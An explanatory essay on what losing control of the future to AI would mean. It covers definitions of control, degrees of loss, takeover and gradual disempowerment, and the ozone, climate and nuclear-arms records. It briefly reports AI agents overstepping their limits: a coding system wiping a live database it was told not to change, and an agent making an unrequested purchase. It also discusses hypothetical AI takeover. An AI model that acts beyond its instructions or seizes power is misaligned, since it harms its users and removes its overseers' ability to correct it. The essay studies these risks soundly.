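# Has humanity already lost control of its future, and what would losing control to AI require?

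## What does it mean for humanity to have control, and to lose it?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is the possibility that people lose the power to direct AI systems or, because of those systems, to shape their own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry, which is nearly as old as the computer. Governments and AI companies now address it in laws and safety policies. Some researchers fear a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and in the state. Some writers reply that humanity never had control of its future and so cannot lose it.

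These people disagree about what "control" means as well as about the facts. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long treatments of the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal, for them, is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

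Each condition for control rules out some outcomes. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. An honest lottery player does not control whether they win, because winning would be luck. Faster-than-light travel is ruled out because physics forbids it. A Moon landing was unattainable for most of history but attainable by the middle of the twentieth century, so what counts as attainable depends on who sets the goal and when.

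Chin and colleagues separate the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system*, which is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. A company is an entity, and its trucks, drivers and bonus schemes are its system. An entity controls a goal if the goal is plausible and at least one system available to the entity has a high chance of achieving it. The entity may still fail. It may also control a goal without controlling every part, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

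A claim about control therefore needs to specify who is in control and at what level. When the *Titanic* sank, its captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage but still reached America, later than planned.

### Four requirements, and a city's drinking water

Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs to be in control. They borrow much of the list from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, living things and organisations. A city that wants safe drinking water, for example, needs all four.

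The council has to be able to set goals and change them. Suppose it resolves that water from every tap will be safe to drink. Known treatments make this achievable, but it won't happen without action, because untreated river water would make people ill. The goal requires smaller ones, such as a chlorine dose and a timetable for replacing old pipes. The council loses control at this stage if it cannot get enough members together to vote, or if it deadlocks on the water budget, even if it governs everything else well. It also loses control if it cannot revise its goals. Suppose a factory upstream starts discharging a solvent that the city's thirty-year-old safety standard does not mention. If the council cannot update the standard, the waterworks can meet it every day while the water becomes unsafe.

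Next comes a working *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. Staff sample the water, choose a dose and run the pumps, and the next sample shows them what the dose did. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists four ways for such a loop to fail, and a waterworks could suffer any of them:

- An operator reads a correct test result and sets the wrong dose anyway.
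- The laboratory needs a day to culture bacteria, so the operator is treating yesterday's river.
- The operator orders the right dose and a jammed pump never delivers it.
- The dose arrives, but the contaminant is a parasite that chlorine does not kill.

The parasite also exposes a gap in the third requirement, *requisite variety*, which means having enough different responses to meet the disturbances that a situation can produce. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the idea as a law in 1956. If the river can carry six contaminants, each needing its own treatment, and the plant has only four of those treatments, it cannot treat the other two, however skilled its staff. Better sensing and quicker decisions will not help. The speed and number of responses matter too. A repair crew that can mend one burst main a day may cope for years and then fail in the week when ten burst together.

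Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. If the city owns an ultraviolet unit that would kill the parasite but forbids staff to run it because of the electricity bill, the unit adds only to the city's intrinsic variety.

The last requirement is that sub-goals align. A city relies on managers, contractors and laboratories to treat its water, and their own aims need to fit the city's only where they meet. A manager whose bonus depends on the share of samples that pass can raise it by sampling the cleanest taps. Two city departments can also get in each other's way, as when the fire service flushes its hydrants and stirs up sediment in the mains. Keeping bills low this year may also use up the money for next decade's pipes. Stricter rules could help, but Chin and colleagues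 point out that enforced alignment usually reduces effective variety. For example, a technician who may do only what the manual says cannot improvise when the river carries something it doesn't cover.

The four requirements overlap, so one failure often has several fair descriptions. Chin and colleagues give the example of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. The space shuttle's rubber seals could not cope with a cold morning, which is a lack of variety. It is equally fair to say that NASA's aim of launching often had come into conflict with its aim of launching safely. An investigator who considered only the seals would not address the launch schedule.

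A more serious difficulty is that Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, and to the context. An entity could then stay in control by lowering its goals. A city that gave up on providing safe tap water, and aimed only to reliably tell residents to boil it, would still seem to be in control. The framework partly addresses this by counting giving up at the first failed goal as a loss of control, and losing the ability to set goals in one area as a partial loss. But it doesn't specify how ambitious an entity's goals must remain.

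For humanity, then, it seems better to fix the goals in advance. These goals concern the large outcomes of civilisation, such as whether people have enough to eat, whether wars start, and who governs. Humanity loses control over its future when humans can no longer shape such outcomes, even if no AI system has broken its rules.

### Losing an AI system and losing an outcome

Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. This can happen without people losing the things they care about, and vice versa. Chin and colleagues object that writers often assume the first leads to the second without showing how.

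Suppose the city installs an AI controller to set its chlorine dose. One night the controller stops following its instructions, and staff cannot shut it down from the control room. The city has lost control of the AI system, but it still controls its water supply because a technician can close a valve and dose the water by hand from a spare tank.

Suppose instead that the controller obeys every instruction for ten years, and the waterworks sees no reason to replace the technicians who retire. Then a flood knocks the controller out, and nobody left on the staff knows how to dose by hand. The city loses its water even though it always had full authority over the controller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cites a study of a similar loss of skill, in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three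 months after AI support was introduced. The effect was modest and comes from a single study, but it did not depend on any AI system disobeying anyone.

People can lose control because of AI that belongs to someone else. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The court loses control because it faces more disturbances than it has responses for, and no AI system gains that control. Every system involved may be doing what its user asked, so anyone watching only for disobedient AI would miss the loss.

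Chin and colleagues also hope for the opposite case, in which humanity keeps control of what it values without directly controlling AI systems. The waterworks example suggests this could happen when people have a fallback they can use. The city got through the night it lost control of the system because it had a valve, a spare tank and somebody who knew how to use them. Without those, losing control of the system would also have meant losing control of the outcome.

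### What the official definitions count

Official definitions of losing control focus on the AI system, but they differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without requiring that control be hard to regain.

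*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two incidents that may or may not count as losses of control, depending on the definition. In one, a coding system wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases a person failed to direct a system reliably, which is a loss of control on a literal reading of the Code. Neither comes close to meeting the International Report's definition, because people could easily take charge again.

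Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant the definition to cover something as small as one deleted database. The Code lists loss of control among "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one deleted database meets neither condition. Their reading of the drafters' intent is reasonable, though the definition itself includes neither requirement.

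The International Report's wording has also changed. Its 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Stix and colleagues noted that this phrase left unclear whether a scenario counts if recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes such scenarios. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency planning, bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The difference matters in practice because responders can work towards recovery only if it is still possible.

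The two documents also differ in which cases they cover. The International Report's chapter on loss of control deals with *active* cases, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote sets aside *passive* cases, in which people come to rely on AI so widely that their control erodes, though the Report covers some of this under human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus includes both kinds in its definition. The city with the rebellious controller is therefore relevant to both documents, but the city whose technicians retired fits the Singapore definition much better.

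### How bad, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term with degrees along two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is both to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the harmful process it has started.

Stix and colleagues call the mildest degree *deviation*, which causes some harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. The deleted database belongs here, and they would rather not call it loss of control. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great expense. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as in their example of human extinction.

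To draw the boundaries they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic cost. Stix and colleagues turned each estimate into a score on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, which is the upper limit for deviation. The dollar threshold comes from a 2011 United States homeland-security assessment, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in losses, so none counts as deviation. Eight are bounded losses of control, including failures of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics and a war. The other four are strict losses of control, and all involve extinction.

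The count is useful for showing what researchers have in mind when they write concretely. Stix and colleagues think society will probably drift into a "state of vulnerability" to such events, and they want officials to plan for the bounded kind as well as the extreme one. The graph is a weaker measure than it looks because, lacking better data, they used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. Each scenario therefore gets the same score on both axes, so the graph cannot show a harm that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief.

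The slow loss of human influence might look roughly like a mild, permanent harm for much of its course. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". A dollar scale would have measured it badly anyway, because if people lost their say over the future while the economy grew, the estimated cost could be zero, or even a gain. Stix and colleagues describe the top of their scale as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future, but their only examples at that level are ones in which nobody survives.

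### Powerless without being extinct

Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, names three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key part in determining humanity's future.

Any of these could happen to the city. Under domination, AI systems might cut off water to districts that disobeyed them. Under incapacitation, they might never give anyone an order, but take so much of the river for their own purposes that the waterworks could no longer supply the taps. Under disenfranchisement, the water might be excellent, but AI systems would decide where the reservoirs went and how large the city grew. In Chin and colleagues' terms, incapacitation takes away people's ability to achieve goals, while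 disenfranchisement means they no longer set the largest ones. People could live comfortably under disenfranchisement, and some might not mind it.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who study gradual disempowerment, distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, humans hold a shrinking share of influence, though they may be richer than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even their own basic needs. Suppose humans direct 90% of the world's resources today and 10% later, after total resources have grown twentyfold. Humans would then direct more than twice as much as they do now but be outweighed nine to one. They might find it easier than ever to achieve goals that need only their own resources, such as getting a house or a meal, but might be unable to achieve goals that depend on prevailing over others, such as deciding how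 to use a river.

Whether a loss of control can be undone is separate from how bad it is. A loss of control is *irreversible* if undoing it is impossible or would cost more than anyone able to attempt it could bear. This test is stricter than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where extreme cost is enough. If removing the AI controller would take ten years of the city's budget, recovery would be extremely costly, but the loss of control would be irreversible only if neither the city nor anyone else able to help could pay.

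Irreversibility also differs from what Stix and colleagues call persistence. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and they leave out the work of standing the fallen ones up again. For humanity's future, the time needed to repair a harm matters more than the time needed to stop it. The city might halt a chemical leak within the hour but need thirty years to clean the ground beneath it.

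Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply much the same test to whole societies. They define humanity as permanently disempowered when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means to regain it. They allow that this could happen amid material prosperity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* likewise notes that an irreversible loss of control would continue indefinitely but need not end in extinction.

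Handing work to AI is not in itself a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may still hold the right to decide, have replacements available, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that lets an AI system set its chlorine dose still controls its water as long as it could take the job back. To find out whether it could, the city would have to switch the system off and try to do without it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happens, especially in advance.

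## Has humanity ever controlled where civilisation goes?

People who warn about losing control of the future assume that humanity has some control to lose. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, has questioned that assumption. He points out that over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, or that slavery and disease would become common. Nobody really chose the modern industrial world either. Garfinkel argues that as long as strong competition or random drift persists, no generation gets to choose the future.

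Farming shows how this can happen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains that farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win conflicts over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake humans ever made. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

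Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent, so their failure to choose is weak evidence about what people with telephones and treaties could do. Some groups have also had a lasting influence, and Garfinkel accepts that the early Christians did. But he thinks technological and economic change matters more over long periods. He guesses that without it, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much as it did from that of 10,000 BC, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

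Drift can change a civilisation even without competition. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human culture can produce a very wide range of values with or without AI, and that people who fear value drift therefore have no reason to single out AI. Garfinkel disagrees because human biology pulls people towards certain values, and AI systems need not share that pull. He adds that this is a reason to expect a worse outcome, not less freedom to choose the outcome.

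### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer, takes the argument further. He treats the world's people and all their technology as a single physical system, the *technosphere*, comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. It includes farms, phones and art museums as well as armies, companies and governments. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, proposes six rules for how people relate to it:

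1. *Inaccessibility.* Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people within them. A tax system, for example, reaches a taxpayer only through something like a letter or an official.
2. *Impotence.* Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
3. *Control.* A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than they do.
4. *Reciprocity.* A person can interact directly only with systems of their own size, such as a car, and not with a microchip or the whole technosphere.
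5. *Performance.* Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. *Provision.* The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

The rule of control rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs enough different responses to handle what a system does. A warship has thousands of parts, but its designers arranged them so that a crew can manage the ship's behaviour. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, quotes Haff's remark that the technosphere "is not a giant version of a navy ship". Nobody designed it, so nobody matched its behaviour to what human operators can handle. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, adds that it has kept running worldwide for years although people do not understand its dynamics. He takes this as a sign that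 it has more ways of behaving than would-be controllers know about or could regulate.

But people might still be able to control a system in the respects they care about, even if no one understands it. They need only enough different responses to counter the things that threaten their goal. The health workers who eradicated smallpox, for example, could ignore nearly everything else happening in the technosphere.

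The rule also compares the technosphere with a single person, but an organisation can have many more responses than any of its members. Haff counts organisations, including whole nation states, as parts of the technosphere. By that definition, a government that bans a chemical is the technosphere altering itself, and nothing people do together could count as human control. Haff also has not counted the behaviours on either side of the comparison. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, cautions that applying the law to human institutions or whole nations is arguably "more art than science".

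Haff's view is less absolute than the rules suggest. In a published conversation with Hörl, he accepted that people control technology locally, but compared them at the large scale to "a molecule in a wave". He also thinks people can influence the technosphere, though it tends to resist changes that would compromise its functioning. He advises giving up the idea of control and seeking a compromise, such as accepting rising energy use while directing the growth into medicine or carbon capture. If people could do that, they would be shaping a large outcome of their civilisation.

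The rules of performance and provision matter most for the dispute about AI. People cannot simply leave the technosphere. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* quotes Haff's estimate that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. The technosphere also still depends on human labour, and on Haff's account that is why it has to provide for people. If machines could do that work, this reason would disappear. Someone could therefore accept Haff's whole theory and still expect AI to leave humans much worse off than they are now.

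### Who would be in control?

Haff acknowledges Langdon Winner as a forerunner. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea, long present in political thought, that technology has escaped human direction. In a later essay he compared the way people deal with technology to sleepwalking. They think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down, so they don't ask what using them will do in the long run. The makers of a technology are seldom its users, and daily life changes around it while everyone attends to smaller matters. People could in principle correct the problem Winner describes by paying attention, but Haff's rules describe limits that attention would not remove.

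In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Lee concludes that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". He considers whether "we" could mean Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians, but doubts that even engineers control what they make. He calls the belief that technology comes from deliberate, top-down design *digital creationism*. In his view, software engineers are more like a source of mutations, and their tools, their languages and the culture into which they release a product affect what it becomes more than their decisions do.

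One of Lee's examples counts against him. The French philosopher Alain observed that boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats, and that badly made boats sank before anyone could copy them, so sinking in effect determined which designs survived. Even if the builders could not explain why a hull worked, they wanted boats that floated and reliably got them, which is control under the definition that Chin and colleagues use. Selection takes control away from people when what survives differs from what they want, as it did for the hunter-gatherers.

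Lee's better examples come from digital technology. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so a law that constrains only the company may miss half of the process. He says privacy laws have produced small print and pop-ups without protecting much privacy, though he offers no measurements. Even so, he wants people to keep trying to "nudge" technology through incentives, penalties and education, and remarks that gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. If he is right, people still have some control over technology that they could lose.

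His question about "we" also has a less comfortable answer. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, contrasts two ways of understanding global technology, as a strategy of humanity towards nature or as a strategy of some humans over others. If the second is right, some people may long have steered civilisation without humanity as a whole ever controlling it.

### Markets and companies

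Some critics say that markets and companies are unsteered agents that already run much of the world. Haff makes the most literal version of this claim. He holds that every system has an "intrinsic purpose", to ensure its own survival, though he adds that this does not imply consciousness or intention.

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on what drives history, makes a more careful version of the case. People created laws, political institutions and companies, but cannot easily change them. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas add pressures that nobody intended. For example, many people like to eat meat, and market forces have turned their separate preferences into factory farming, which many find repugnant. The essay compares such pressures to "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for the forces that arise when many people pursue what they want without good ways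 to coordinate.

Calling a market an agent seems to go too far. A market has effects nobody intended, but it does not set goals or make plans. A company does both, and people can steer it to some extent. The essay points out that a company can still make money while serving the values of its owners and employees, partly because its competitors cannot instantly expand to replace it. Those competitors also depend on people with consciences. AI-led businesses might have neither limitation, and companies that spent money on values other than profit would then find it harder to survive. The critics' description may therefore fit the future better than the present.

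### The Choice Transition

The same essay asks what would have to change for people to choose civilisation's long-run course. It lists three barriers to deliberate steering, which means shaping large, long-term outcomes by foresight and choice:

- People understand little about long-run trajectories or how their actions affect them.
- Many people care mainly about short-term results.
- People struggle to work together, even towards goals they share.

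None of the barriers is absolute. The framers of the United States constitution and the campaigners against slavery looked well beyond their own time, and their efforts partly succeeded. But every large effort the essay considers also had important consequences that nobody expected. People in the 1870s presumably didn't want their descendants to live with nuclear weapons and climate change.

A *Choice Transition* would occur if an agent or coalition with enough power overcame all three barriers. That agent or coalition would need the foresight to understand and shape new forces as they emerged, serious concern for long-term consequences, and the ability to coordinate on what it thought good. After that, no major new force would gain much influence unless those in charge had accepted it. They would not need to be all-powerful or agree about everything, and a liberal democracy with a well-informed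 electorate might qualify.

AI could help humanity steer by improving forecasts or making agreements easier to reach. For example, two governments might let AI negotiators see their secrets and strike a bargain, then delete the negotiators so that neither side's secrets got out. But AI could also intensify competition until nobody had resources to spare for steering. The essay's best guess is that a Choice Transition will very probably happen at some point and is unlikely ever to reverse.

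A Choice Transition would not necessarily put humanity in control. The essay's possible choosers include a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator and a single AI system. Even a well-meaning generation of humans would pose a problem. The essay cites C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would have less power.

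### Will people choose, or will competition decide?

Assadi calls the alternative an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election.

An evolutionary future could come about if technology stopped advancing and the most competitive practices at that point stayed in place indefinitely. Competition might also change what the competitors value, so anyone who later halted it would choose with altered values. Assadi imagines digital minds under pressure to become better at their jobs. In an extreme case that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might lose consciousness if it did not help them compete.

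The modern world doesn't look much like this. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom to adopt uncompetitive policies is temporary. Following Hanson, he argues that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push it back to subsistence. Rapid technological change also protects uncompetitive practices today, because conditions shift before selection can eliminate them, but that protection would end if technological change slowed enough.

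He sees three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- *World government.* A single authority could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- *Strong multilateral coordination.* Groups could restrain themselves without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. They enforced the arrangement themselves.
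- *Strong defensive advantage.* A group that could not be conquered could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships able to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, the chance of one is at least the chance that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

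Someone who puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely, assuming that humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. To get the figure below 1%, they would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but argues that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence.

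The true probability could be higher than this minimum, because the three conditions only make choice possible. A world government might collapse, or fail to foresee what its policies would do. Assadi leaves open whether anyone could know enough about long-run consequences to choose the future. Lack of such knowledge is the first barrier in *On the emergence of history's reins*. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that competition always wins unless one of the three conditions holds. The history of farming supports this assumption, but uncompetitive practices survive in the modern world even though none of the conditions is fully met. Assadi has to assume that these practices will eventually disappear.

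Assadi also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could let humanity choose its future. AGI systems need not age or die, and their operators might be able to reset them if their goals drifted. Assadi would say humanity had chosen even if only "some group of humans" had picked the goals, but Lee would question whether that group counts as "we".

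World government carries a similar danger. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no rivals to fall behind and no outside world where people could see alternatives. Such a state might end competition and leave nearly everyone with less control than before.

### Can people lose control they never had?

Lee's conclusion follows only if "control" means the same thing throughout. Even if humanity has never controlled where civilisation goes, it could still lose the influence it has and the chance to gain control.

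Garfinkel, Haff and Lee mostly mean control in a strong sense, in which humanity as a whole deliberately chooses where civilisation goes. They are probably right that it has never done so. But people who fear losing the future to AI can mean control in a weaker sense, in which humans shape large outcomes even if nobody chooses them. When farming spread, nobody chose the result, but human decisions and needs produced it. Farmers and hunter-gatherers were both human, so humans would go on shaping what happened next whichever side won. If AI systems competed with each other, humans might not keep even this weaker control.

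People could also lose control over their own lives. Garfinkel says the people in *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world, may have not much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but far less over their own lives. Many people now never chose industrial civilisation, but they can change jobs, move house or help vote out a government. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that people could already lose control long before AI existed, and that AI far short of superintelligence could make them lose more.

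The last thing at risk is humanity's potential to gain control of its future, which one reply to Garfinkel says could be lost even if humanity has never had that control. People's partial progress against the three barriers suggests that this potential is real. Garfinkel suggests that the worry might really be about missing a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control.

A bolder version of the claim is that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so the transition to AI is humanity's first and last opportunity to steer it. This is less likely to be true, because it also assumes that AI's control is inevitable and that no later chance will arise. Its defenders reply that the stakes would be so high that people should perhaps act as though it were true. This argument concerns priorities and doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Garfinkel notes that missing the opportunity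 would be bad only if the people choosing would have done better than competition and drift.

Technically reliable AI would not be enough to secure that opportunity. Garfinkel compares missing it to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. He attributes that failure much more to politics than to the technology's design. Even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended, humanity could still fail to agree on where it wanted to go.

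## How well do people steer the planet today?

Governments have sometimes agreed on goals, including for the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear weapons. During 2026, company heads and politicians argued about whether to set one for the pace of AI development. These cases give some idea of how much control people have now. In each, people had to notice a problem, agree on a goal, act on it and achieve it. The last step matters because Chin and colleagues count an entity as in control only if it reliably achieves the goals it sets.

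### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out such gases, and every country has since ratified it.

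Countries then largely kept their promises, and have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP (2022), the UN Environment Programme. The ozone layer responds slowly because many of these gases stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization, reports that levels of these substances high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

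Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026. Much of the result is still a forecast. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reports only limited, low-confidence evidence that ozone outside the Antarctic has recovered since 1996.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the Montreal Protocol's effect. WMO (2026) measured a peak ozone loss of 36.7 million tons in 2025, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. A year later the hole was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at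 their 2000 peak. His estimate is better evidence because it separates the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather.

The treaty also has a loophole that exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as ingredients, or *feedstocks*, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that this exemption assumed only 0.5% of the feedstock would leak and production would decline. They now project leaks of 3.6%. This could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the mid-latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. MIT reports that if leakage continues at that rate, total emissions will level off around 2045 and fall by only half by 2100.

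Governments can still fix this, and they have amended the treaty before. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. NOAA estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries comply.

### The climate

Governments have known about global warming for decades and have an agreed goal. In Paris in 2015 they promised to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. In October 2026 UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report concluded that the chance of staying at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot had gone. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the report's projections for 2100:

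- If governments continue their current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C.
- If they carry out their climate pledges in full, it reaches 2.6°C.
- If they also meet their net-zero targets, under which they would stop adding greenhouse gases overall, it reaches about 2.1°C.

Most of the shortfall comes from failing to act. On the report's best remaining path, emissions fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries have pledged cuts of 11–15%, at most a third of that. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked.

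Even so, people have lowered projected warming. It was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. According to UNEP's summary of the 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is harder to say how much of the improvement anyone planned, since some of it came from technology getting cheaper, partly because of public subsidies.

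Year-to-year changes in projected warming can mislead. The 2025 report projected 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C the year before, though PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that new methods explained 0.1°C of the fall. The 2026 figure is back at 2.6°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributes this to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to researchers revising past emissions upwards. The gap between pledges and policies also looks narrower, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

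UNEP has changed its benchmark too. It now measures pledges against a path that peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Against that path, the most ambitious pledges leave an emissions gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 25 billion against the path in the previous year's report. UNEP is open about the change, and a goal nobody can now reach is not much use for planning, but part of the gap closed because UNEP changed the path.

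The new path also depends on people removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, or roughly eight years of current emissions. Nobody knows whether they can do this. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate adds around 0.1°C to peak warming.

Climate is one of nine *planetary boundaries*, limits that scientists have proposed for keeping the Earth in the stable state in which civilisation developed. In September 2025 the Planetary Health Check, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, counted seven boundaries that humanity had crossed, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Ozone was one of the two still uncrossed. The count is a poor measure of failed steering, though, because governments never adopted the nine boundaries as goals. For several of them, people noticed a problem but never agreed on what to do.

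### Nuclear weapons

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States and Russia now hold more than 5,000 each. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts their combined share at 86%, which implies a world total of around 12,000. Treaties account for some of this fall, and the end of the Cold War accounts for much of it, as both sides scrapped weapons they no longer wanted.

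The treaties have a patchy record. START I, signed in 1991, remained in force until 2009. START II never took effect. New START, from 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range weapons ready for use) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so each country had to rely largely on its own intelligence to monitor the other.

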